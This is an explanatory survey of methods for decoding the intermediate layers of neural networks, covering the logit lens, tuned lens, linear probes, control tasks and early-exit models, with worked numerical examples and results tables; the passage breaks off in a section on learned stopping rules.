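# The logit lens, the tuned lens and earlier ways of decoding the intermediate layers of transformers

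## How a hidden layer can be turned into words

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers, a few dozen layers alter that list one after another, and a final component turns the result into a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Normally the model turns only the final list into a prediction, but since 2016 researchers have found ways to do the same with the intermediate lists. Some wanted to save computing time by stopping before the last layer, and others wanted to see how a model arrives at its answer.

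The best known of these methods, the logit lens, applies a trained model's last component, unchanged, to the numbers at an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named it in an August 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) refined the method by first passing the numbers through a small learned correction.

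### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds one vector per token, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token of its input. In the largest GPT-2, that vector has 1,600 numbers and stays that length through all 48 layers. The hidden state at a given layer is the model's vector for one token position after that layer.

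Each layer works by addition. If $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, the next one is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything the next layer computes. That computation has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier positions (so the update depends on those as well, although the formula leaves them out), and a feed-forward block, which treats each position separately. The running sum has a name of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

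Between these steps the model rescales its vectors to keep training stable. The usual operation, layer normalisation, takes a vector $z$ and computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 and other recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that early transformers normalised the output of each block, while modern ones normalise the input. The modern arrangement leaves the running sum itself unnormalised as it passes up the model, and Belrose and colleagues designed their method for this arrangement.

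### From a hidden state to a prediction

The output head normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The multiplication takes the dot product of the hidden state with each of these token vectors. The results are the logits, one unnormalised score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

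$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

As a small example, suppose a model has three tokens, hidden states of two numbers and no normalisation. The token vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". A final hidden state of (3, 1) then gives logits of 3, 1 and −4, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.88 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.001 for "the".

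Suppose the hidden state some layers earlier was (1, 0.5), and the later layers added (2, 0.5). The earlier vector has the right number of entries for the output head, so one can feed it in. The logits are then 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and the probabilities are about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. "Cat" already has the highest probability, though not by much. Direct decoding means applying a trained model's own output head, unchanged, to an intermediate hidden state in this way. Belrose and colleagues write it as the model's full computation with all the later updates set to zero.

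The standard measure of how far such a reading lies from the model's final one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a final distribution $p$ and an intermediate distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This measure is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. In the example it is about 0.21 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. (The unit for base 2 logarithms is the bit, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.36, so the measure is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Nostalgebraist first described the post's values as progress along a path, then added a correction after a commenter objected.

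### Why the head might work halfway up

Part of the case for direct decoding is algebraic. The final hidden state is a sum, and multiplying it by the unembedding gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding the products. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split the final logits into one contribution from each component and one from the original embedding. If we ignore normalisation, decoding a layer directly therefore gives the sum of the contributions up to that layer. In the example, the earlier layers contribute (1, 0.5, −1.5) and the later ones (2, 0.5, −2.5), which add up to the final logits (3, 1, −4).

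A partial sum may look nothing like the total, because the large terms may come last or later terms may cancel earlier ones. The post *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why the total might instead build up gradually. First, each layer computes the old state plus a change, so leaving the state alone is very easy to learn. This tends to keep all the layers in the same coordinate system unless there is some reason to switch. Second, most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of a model's weights. One change of size 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 1 add 10 in total, so training should favour many small changes to the state over one large one. Both reasons are plausible and would fit the observations, but the post doesn't test either.

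Weight tying also seems to help in GPT-2. The model uses the same matrix for input and output, so the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding. A hidden state therefore starts as a token vector and ends in a space where the model uses those same vectors to score possible next tokens. The intermediate states might well be interpretable in that space too.

Tying was originally justified as a way to improve language models, not to read their hidden states. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) showed that it made recurrent networks, the dominant language models of the time, smaller and better. In one model tested on a standard collection of news text, tying cut the number of parameters from 66 million to 51 million and lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is left to choose between,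 so lower is better. The paper also reported that the shared matrix ends up more like an output matrix than an input one, because each training step adjusts the output vector of every word in the vocabulary but the input vector of only the word the model has just read.

A decade later Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same in transformers. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. Early hidden states were harder to turn into predictions in the tied model, although a shared matrix that mostly serves the output ought to make this easier. Even with a learned correction at each layer, the prediction decoded at the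 bottom of the tied model differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits of KL divergence, against 7.0 bits in the untied model. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of a tied model have to work with input vectors shaped for predicting the output. The two models were also trained on different versions of the data, so tying may not account for the whole gap, although two other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

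Direct decoding does not need tying, since it uses only the output matrix. Tying does affect the result of decoding the embedding, before the first layer. If normalisation is left out, a tied model's direct path from embedding to unembedding gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product is the same in either order. With separate matrices the scores can differ, and Elhage and colleagues argue that the direct path then helps to represent how often one token follows another.

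Many larger models have since stopped tying the embedding and unembedding matrices. Lopardo and colleagues report that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those with 8 billion or more are untied. OLMo 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are also untied. Tying is now used mainly in smaller models, where the embedding takes up a large share of the parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as examples.

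### Why nothing guarantees it

Ordinary training scores only the model's final output, so a middle layer can encode information in an unusual way without increasing the loss, as long as the later layers have learned to handle it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies the critical limitation of the logit lens as its assumption that an intermediate hidden state is already in the format the output layer needs.

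In the three-token example, suppose the middle layer held the same information turned by 90 degrees, as (−0.5, 1) instead of (1, 0.5). The logits would then be −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The head would pick "dog", with a probability of about 0.69, and the KL divergence from the final distribution would rise from 0.21 to about 1.32 nats. The readout would fail even though the model had lost no information, and the later layers could still reach (3, 1) by adding (3.5, 0).

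The repair is a map that takes any vector $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. It turns (−0.5, 1) back into (1, 0.5), and the head gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 again. A translator is a learned map of this kind, from one layer's hidden states to the form the output head takes as input. It is linear if it only multiplies by a matrix and affine if it also adds a constant vector, which can account for what the later layers add on average. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the problem with middle layers this way, as a rotated basis that a learned affine map for each layer can correct. A pure rotation is the simplest case, but a translator with an unrestricted matrix can do much more than undo one. It could map (−0.5, 1) directly to (3, 1), and so perform the later layers' computation itself.

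Rotation harms direct decoding only when it differs from layer to layer, because the unembedding then matches only the last layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Direct decoding would still work, because the unembedding would rotate too. In theory, then, no single coordinate should have special meaning, but some do in practice, and Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm.

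Each layer of a transformer adds an update to its input vector, so a sudden turn requires a large update. Turning a vector by 90 degrees without changing its length takes an update 1.41 times as long as the vector itself. A turn of 10 degrees takes an update only 0.17 times as long, and nine such turns in the same direction make 90 degrees. Neighbouring layers will therefore probably encode the same information in quite similar ways, while layers far apart may not. Belrose and colleagues call this gradual change in encoding representational drift.

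Work on making models smaller gives some indirect evidence that hidden states turn from layer to layer. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) rotates a model's hidden states so that they vary mostly along a few coordinates, then deletes the other coordinates. The paper proves that applying a single rotation to the entire model leaves its output unchanged, but the directions of greatest variation differed between blocks, so each block needed its own rotation. The path that carries the running sum also needed an extra matrix to convert from one rotation to the next. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so its layers would have to produce the same effect through their updates. The result is weaker evidence of turning than it may seem, because the directions of greatest variation also shift when later layers merely add new information in directions that earlier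 ones left unused.

Direct decoding can also miss information without giving a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues found that token vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. If the hidden state in the example had a third number, in a dimension that none of the token vectors occupy, that number could take any value without changing the probabilities.

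### Four questions to ask of any method

Methods for decoding intermediate layers come from different fields and have different names, and some that look alike do quite different things. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Did anyone train the model's weights for intermediate decoding? Some models learn from the start to give usable answers at several depths, so that they can stop at an intermediate layer when the input is easy. This is early exit. Readable middle layers in such a model are a product of that training, and no evidence about ordinary transformers. In a frozen model, whose weights stay as they were while a researcher attaches something to it, they are a discovery.

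2. Is the readout the model's own head, a new head, or a translator followed by the model's own head? A new head is a kind of probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a frozen model's hidden states. For the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding has about 80 million adjustable numbers per layer and a translator about 2.6 million. The model's own head has none. The more a readout can learn, the harder it is to know whether a good prediction was already present in the hidden state or whether the readout worked it out.

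3. Is the training target absent, the true label, or the model's own output? Direct decoding trains nothing and needs no target. Suppose that in the example the text really continues with "dog". A readout that learns from true labels gains by finding any trace of "dog" in the hidden state, even one that the model itself never uses. One that learns from the model's own output aims at 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001, mistake included. Training one predictor to match another's probabilities in this way is called distillation, and Belrose and colleagues chose it so that their readout would have no incentive to learn more than the model had.

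4. Was the purpose speed, performance or understanding? An engineer who wants a faster or more accurate model can judge a readout by its answers alone. For someone who wants to know how the model works, right answers are not enough, because information can be present in a hidden state without playing any part in what the model does next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the logit lens correlational for this reason. To find out whether the model uses what a readout has found, one has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes with it.

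## Layer-by-layer probes, 2016 to 2019

Researchers can find out what information a middle layer holds by training a new classifier on it. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), three groups introduced this idea independently in 2016, two working on language and one on images. The image researchers, Alain and Bengio, called their classifiers probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

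### A new classifier for every layer

Alain and Bengio studied networks that sort pictures into classes. At each layer $k$ they took the network's features $h_k$ and fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

Each layer's probe has its own matrix $W_k$ and vector $b_k$, which it learns from the same class labels as the network. The probe's training signal doesn't pass back into the network, so the probe can't change what it measures. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

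Their main example was ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each block adds an update to its input, as a transformer layer does. A probe on the raw input was wrong on 99% of the validation images. The error rate was 94% after the first of the 16 blocks and 31% after the last, and it rose only once in between, from 76% to 77%.

Some of this fall may come from later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of the image features into a single number, and ResNet-50 has more channels in its later blocks, so the probe had 256 inputs after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But six of the blocks all have 1,024 channels, and the error still fell from 77% to 51% across them.

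A linear classifier can use information about the picture more easily in a deep layer than in an early one, even though the deep layer can't contain more of it. The mutual information between two variables is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other, and processing a signal can never increase its mutual information with the original input. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from them.

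Probe error can fall from layer to layer even when the layers have learned nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, random layers cut the probe error from 8% to 2% before any training. Probes were still useful for finding faults. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but their probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

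Each probe has its own weights, so an error of 51% at some block means that a linear classifier could get 49% of the images right from that block's features. It doesn't show whether the network's own classifier could use those features.

### Refinement along the loss gradient

Alain and Bengio also asked whether successive blocks in a residual network keep refining one representation or replace it with new ones. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for refinement and then tested it.

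Let $F_j(h_j)$ be the update that block $j$ adds to its input, and let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, the quantity that training reduces, when the final classifier receives $h$. If the last block's update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{N-1}) + F_{N-1}(h_{N-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{N-1})}{\partial h_{N-1}}$$

One can expand the first term on the right in the same way, and continue down to the first block:

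$$\mathcal{L}(h_N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that have a negative dot product with the gradient, meaning they point within 90 degrees of the direction of steepest descent. Each block then acts roughly like one step of gradient descent on the features instead of the weights. Only the sum has to be low, so individual blocks can still raise the loss.

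In the three-token model from the previous section, the intermediate state was (1, 0.5), and the later layers added (2, 0.5). Suppose "cat" is the right answer and the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability. The gradient at the intermediate state is then about (−0.46, 0.31), and its dot product with the update, which estimates the change in loss, is −0.76. The loss actually falls by 0.40, from 0.52 to 0.13. The estimate is nearly twice the true change because the approximation holds only for small updates, and this update is longer than the state it modifies.

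Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in four residual networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The average cosine was negative at every block, and more negative at higher blocks. At the last block of ResNet-110, which has 54 residual blocks, it was around −0.1. The features there have 4,096 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the effect is probably real. But a cosine of −0.1 is an angle of about 96 degrees, so most of the update is perpendicular to the gradient.

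Low and high blocks also behaved differently. In a network of ten equally sized blocks, the first few made large changes to the features, with updates up to twice their length. Removing the first block ruined the predictions, while removing most of the higher blocks made little difference. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks mostly build new representations and higher blocks mostly refine an existing answer.

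They applied the final classifier after each block of the network's last stage and found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. They left out the earlier stages of ResNet-110 because the features there have a different shape from the classifier's input. In the ten-block network, the features have the right shape at every block.

A second experiment applied the "network final classifier" to the last five blocks of ResNet-110, using borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. The next block corrected many of these predictions but somewhat increased the loss on images that were already classified correctly. Running the last block 20 more times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on the borderline test images from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five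 images.

This is direct decoding, about three years before nostalgebraist's post. The aim was to understand networks that had no special training for intermediate answers, using their own classifier with nothing added. Unlike the logit lens work, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied networks that classified images into ten classes, and they reported averages over many images instead of showing how the prediction for one input changed. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets a translation model's decoder read intermediate encoder layers. It cites the 2017 paper for gradual refinement, the main intuition behind the logit lens, but doesn't mention that the paper had already applied the classifier to earlier layers.

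### What each transformer layer keeps and predicts

In a left-to-right language model, each hidden state begins as a representation of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how this change happens and how it depends on the training objective.

They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on three tasks. The first model was trained to predict the next token. The second, a masked language model, was trained to restore tokens that had been hidden or replaced. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which makes no predictions itself and only processes the sentence for a decoder.

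Voita and colleagues then estimated the mutual information between a token's identity and its hidden state. Because hidden states are continuous, the researchers first grouped 5 million of them, all from the 1,000 most frequent words, into 10,000 clusters, and used only each state's cluster in the estimate.

- In the next-token model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth.
- In the translation encoder it fell as well, but much less sharply.
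- In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The recovery is possible because attention can bring information back to one position from its neighbours. This doesn't break the rule that processing can't add information, since that rule applies to a layer as a whole and not to each position.

In a second measurement, Voita and colleagues compared how much information each layer held about the current token and about the token to be predicted. For the masked model they used only tokens that had been replaced at random, since otherwise the two are usually the same. In both language models, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the token to be predicted rose. The next-token model also gained information about the grammatical structure to the left of a word, then lost it as information about what comes next built up.

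Voita and colleagues warned that mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample in so many dimensions, and they used other methods for most of the paper. In one check, they mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves closely matched those for mutual information.

The finding fits well with the idea that a prediction forms layer by layer, but it doesn't imply that the output head could decode that prediction from intermediate states. Rotating all the states at one layer would leave the clusters, and therefore the estimate, unchanged, but it could make direct decoding fail completely. The estimate is also an average over millions of tokens, so it doesn't show which word a particular state predicts.

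van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, looked at individual examples. BERT is a masked language model from Google, and they studied versions trained further to pick out the answer to a question from a passage. They plotted the token vectors at each layer along the two directions in which those vectors varied most, and also trained probes for several language tasks.

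They describe four phases. In early layers, tokens group by topic. In middle layers, names group with the things the passage connects them to. In later layers, the question moves close to the sentence that contains the evidence, and in the last layers the answer separates from everything else. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", the word "detention" stands apart at the last layer. The probes fit this order, with recognising names first, linking different mentions of the same thing later, and picking out the relevant sentence near the top.

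The plots also showed some mistakes developing. In one case, the question's tokens had moved close to the wrong sentence by an early layer, and the model took its wrong answer, "lectures", from that sentence. When the model's confidence was low, the tokens often stayed in a single cluster without going through the phases.

The evidence for the phases is weaker than the evidence for Voita and colleagues' trends because much of it consists of plots of selected examples, though van Aken and colleagues also checked the groups with a clustering method in the full space. They examined GPT-2 only briefly, without probes, and found that the answer stayed with the rest of its sentence instead of separating. Plots like these show which tokens lie close together, so a reader who already knows the answer can see it move away from the others, but they don't produce an answer from a middle layer.

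### The precursor that Langedijk and colleagues name

*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, by Saphra and Lopez (2018), came well before the logit lens, but it does not project hidden states into the vocabulary. Langedijk and colleagues cite it, along with one other paper, when they write that the logit lens resembles earlier "projections into vocabulary space".

Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer recurrent language model on Wikipedia, along with separate networks that predicted a label for the next word, such as its part of speech. They wanted to know when during training the language model came to resemble each of these networks. They used SVCCA, which takes the hidden states of two networks on the same text, drops the directions that vary least, and projects the rest onto a shared space where the two sets correlate as strongly as possible. This gives a similarity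 score between 0 and 1. The axes of the shared space are combinations of the two networks' features, and none of them corresponds to a word.

The paper does resemble later decoding methods in its focus on the next word. Most probes at the time looked for information about words the model had already read, but Saphra and Lopez argued that the hidden state is there to predict the next word, and they chose their labels accordingly.

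The other paper Langedijk and colleagues cite does use the vocabulary. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) studied words such as "any" and "ever", which are acceptable in "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not in "Mary ate any cookies". They trained a probe to predict whether the context allowed such a word from the hidden state just before it, and the probe was right 97% of the time. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its output weights resembled the probe's weights, to test whether the model used the same information to predict "any" or "ever".

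That procedure converts a probe, rather than a hidden state, into words, and it gives one ranking for the whole probe instead of a prediction at each position. Jumelet and colleagues also published it nine months after the logit lens post, so neither citation is to an earlier version of the logit lens.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Saphra and Lopez also had doubts about probes. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score well by identifying the word and assigning its usual label. When they trained probes at different stages of their model's training, the scores hardly changed, although the model improved considerably.

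A large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that still distinguish one input from another, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the same probe a second task that the model can't have learned, which they call a control task.

The control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every "dog" is tagged as an adverb. The tags have no linguistic meaning here, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

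They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers whose hidden states many other systems used as input. These are their results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

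The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular method of limiting what probes can learn, rarely helped.

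The test can also change how layers rank. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had found, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, and that this alone may explain its small lead in accuracy. Where Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, Hewitt and Liang compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

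The same problem affects a new output head trained to predict the next token. The head can learn from the training text that "Obama" often follows "Barack", whether or not the model has begun to predict "Obama". Two papers in early 2020 reduced this problem by reusing the model's own frozen head, and the tuned lens reduces it by training on the model's own output.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises control tasks as too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for such a task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for any new word. Low accuracy on the control task therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising, which is only one way a probe might learn a task itself rather than read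 the answer from the model's representations.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different objection after testing a probe based on prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the model's representations can't help with random labels, so that the control score depends only on the probe. That assumption is doubtful because hidden states that identify words clearly also make random tags easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this effect.

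Researchers still use the method despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the part-of-speech version almost unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different shortcut. The paper's probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will let the model recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could score well by learning only a state's position.

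One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

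## Models trained to answer from an early layer, from 2016

Probes on frozen networks show what a middle layer contains. A classifier attached to a middle layer can also save time, because the remaining layers don't have to run if it gives a confident answer. Engineers have built early-exit models on this idea since 2016. Many of these engineers also trained the network itself to give good answers at its middle layers, but researchers who use probes deliberately avoid such training.

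### Side branches in image classifiers

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added side branches to networks that classify images. The paper first appeared at a conference in 2016. Each branch has one or more layers of its own and ends in a classifier, or exit. If $L_n$ is the usual classification loss at exit $n$, computed from the true label, training minimises

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n$$

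where the weights $w_n$ set how much each exit counts. The training signal from every exit passes back into the layers below it, so the early layers learn to serve the early exits as well as the last one.

After training, the network measures its confidence at each exit by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. An input leaves at the first exit where the entropy is below a threshold. In the three-token example from the first section, the intermediate prediction has an entropy of 0.83 nats and the final one 0.37, where the maximum is 1.10. The model would run to the final layer with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would stop at the intermediate layer and give the same answer, "cat".

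On handwritten digits, a small network classified 94% of test images at its first branch and ran 5.4 times faster on a CPU with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder, ResNet-110 classified 41.5% at its first branch. It ran 1.9 times faster, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

Teerapittayanon and colleagues started from ordinary trained networks and trained all the weights together. They argue that early exits give the lower layers a more direct training signal, which leads to features that separate the classes better. They report significantly better results than an earlier method that added linear classifiers without retraining the network. Since joint training changes the lower layers, the accuracy of an early exit doesn't show what those layers could have done before joint training.

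### Correct answers that later layers overturn

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used early classifiers to follow a prediction through a network as well as to save time. They attached six classifiers, each made of a pooling step and one linear layer, at points between about 15% and 90% of the network's total computation. In their main case study, they froze the network and trained only the classifiers, so the network's final predictions did not change.

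They describe a network as overthinking when an early classifier already gives the right answer. Most of the time this only wastes computation. On CIFAR-10, 95% of test images didn't need the full depth. But sometimes the network goes on to give a wrong final answer. Out of every 100 images in a test with 200 classes, VGG-16, a standard image network, misclassified 41, and at least one early classifier had been right about 16 of those. Across the networks and datasets in the study, up to half of all errors were of this kind.

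That figure probably overstates how often a network changes a right answer to a wrong one. It counts an image if any of the six classifiers gets it right, and six guesses at a hard image will sometimes include the right one by luck. The classifiers are also probes with their own weights, so the network's head might not have given the same answers. Some cases do look like real reversals. In one, the first classifier recognises a banana from its overall shape, while the final classifier responds to its exposed top and labels it ice cream.

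Kaya and colleagues got better evidence from a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network label almost any image "dog" if it has a small white square in one corner. On images with the square, accuracy fell from 87% at the fourth early classifier to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final classifier, a drop too large to be due to chance. Letting the network stop at the first confident classifier raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%.

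### One translation model for 36 depths

A transformer for translation has two stacks of layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. *Multi-Layer Softmaxing during Training Neural Machine Translation for Flexible Decoding* (Dabre and Fujita, August 2019) describes how to train a single model that can run with fewer layers in either stack.

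They passed the output of each encoder layer $i$ to the decoder. For each decoder layer $j$, they then applied the output head and computed a loss $L_{i,j}$ against the true translation. In their experiment they averaged the results:

$$L = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_{i,j}$$

With six layers in each stack, this gives 36 losses. The model has 183 million parameters, exactly as many as an ordinary model of the same depth, so all the decoder layers must share one output head. Stopping early in this model is therefore direct decoding, but the model was trained to make it work.

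Dabre and Fujita trained on 5.58 million English–German sentence pairs and compared their model with 36 separately trained ones, one for each combination of depths. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results with all six encoder layers:

| Decoder layers | Separate models, BLEU | Single model, BLEU | Time for the test set, seconds |
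|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 29.35 | 94 |
| 2 | 34.07 | 33.61 | 117 |
| 3 | 34.31 | 34.52 | 155 |
| 4 | 35.35 | 34.61 | 196 |
| 5 | 34.71 | 34.91 | 242 |
| 6 | 34.87 | 34.87 | 265 |

Using two decoder layers instead of six cuts the single model's translation time by more than half and lowers its BLEU score by about 1.3 points. Using only one lowers the score by another 4.3 points. The number of encoder layers makes little difference to translation time, because the encoder runs once per sentence and the decoder once per token. Training the single model took 9.5 times as long as training one ordinary six-layer model, while training all 36 separate models took 25.5 times as long.

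The model has no method for choosing how many layers to use. About half of the test sentences got their best translation from one or two layers in each stack, so a good method could save a lot of time, but the paper leaves that to future work. It also doesn't report the score of an ordinary six-layer model stopped at its second decoder layer, which would have shown how much of the 33.61 BLEU came from the special training.

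### Learning when to stop

Two months later Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, let the depth vary from one token to the next. They left the encoder as it was and put an output classifier on each of the decoder's six blocks. If $h_t^n$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after block $n$, that block's prediction for the next token is

$$p(y_{t+1} \mid h_t^n) = \text{softmax}(W_n h_t^n)$$

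The training loss is a weighted average over the blocks,

$$L_{dec} = -\frac{1}{\sum_n \omega_n}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n \, LL^n$$

where $LL^n$ is the log-probability that classifier $n$ gives to the correct translation. Equal weights worked well. In the smaller of two experiments, on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, each block had its own matrix $W_n$. In the larger, on 35.5 million English–French pairs, all six blocks shared one matrix, which also served as the embedding.

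Varying the depth causes a problem for attention. If one token stops at block 2 and the next continues to block 5, the later token needs to attend to hidden states of the earlier token that the model never computed. Elbayad and colleagues copied the last available state to all the higher blocks. They expected training on such copies to help, but a model trained without them did slightly better (35.5 BLEU against 35.3 with exits chosen at random). They suspect this is because residual connections already carry features from lower blocks to higher ones. Nostalgebraist's argument for direct decoding relies on the same property.

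The stopping rule that worked best on German–English is a small classifier that runs after each block:

$$\chi_t^n = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_t^n + b)$$

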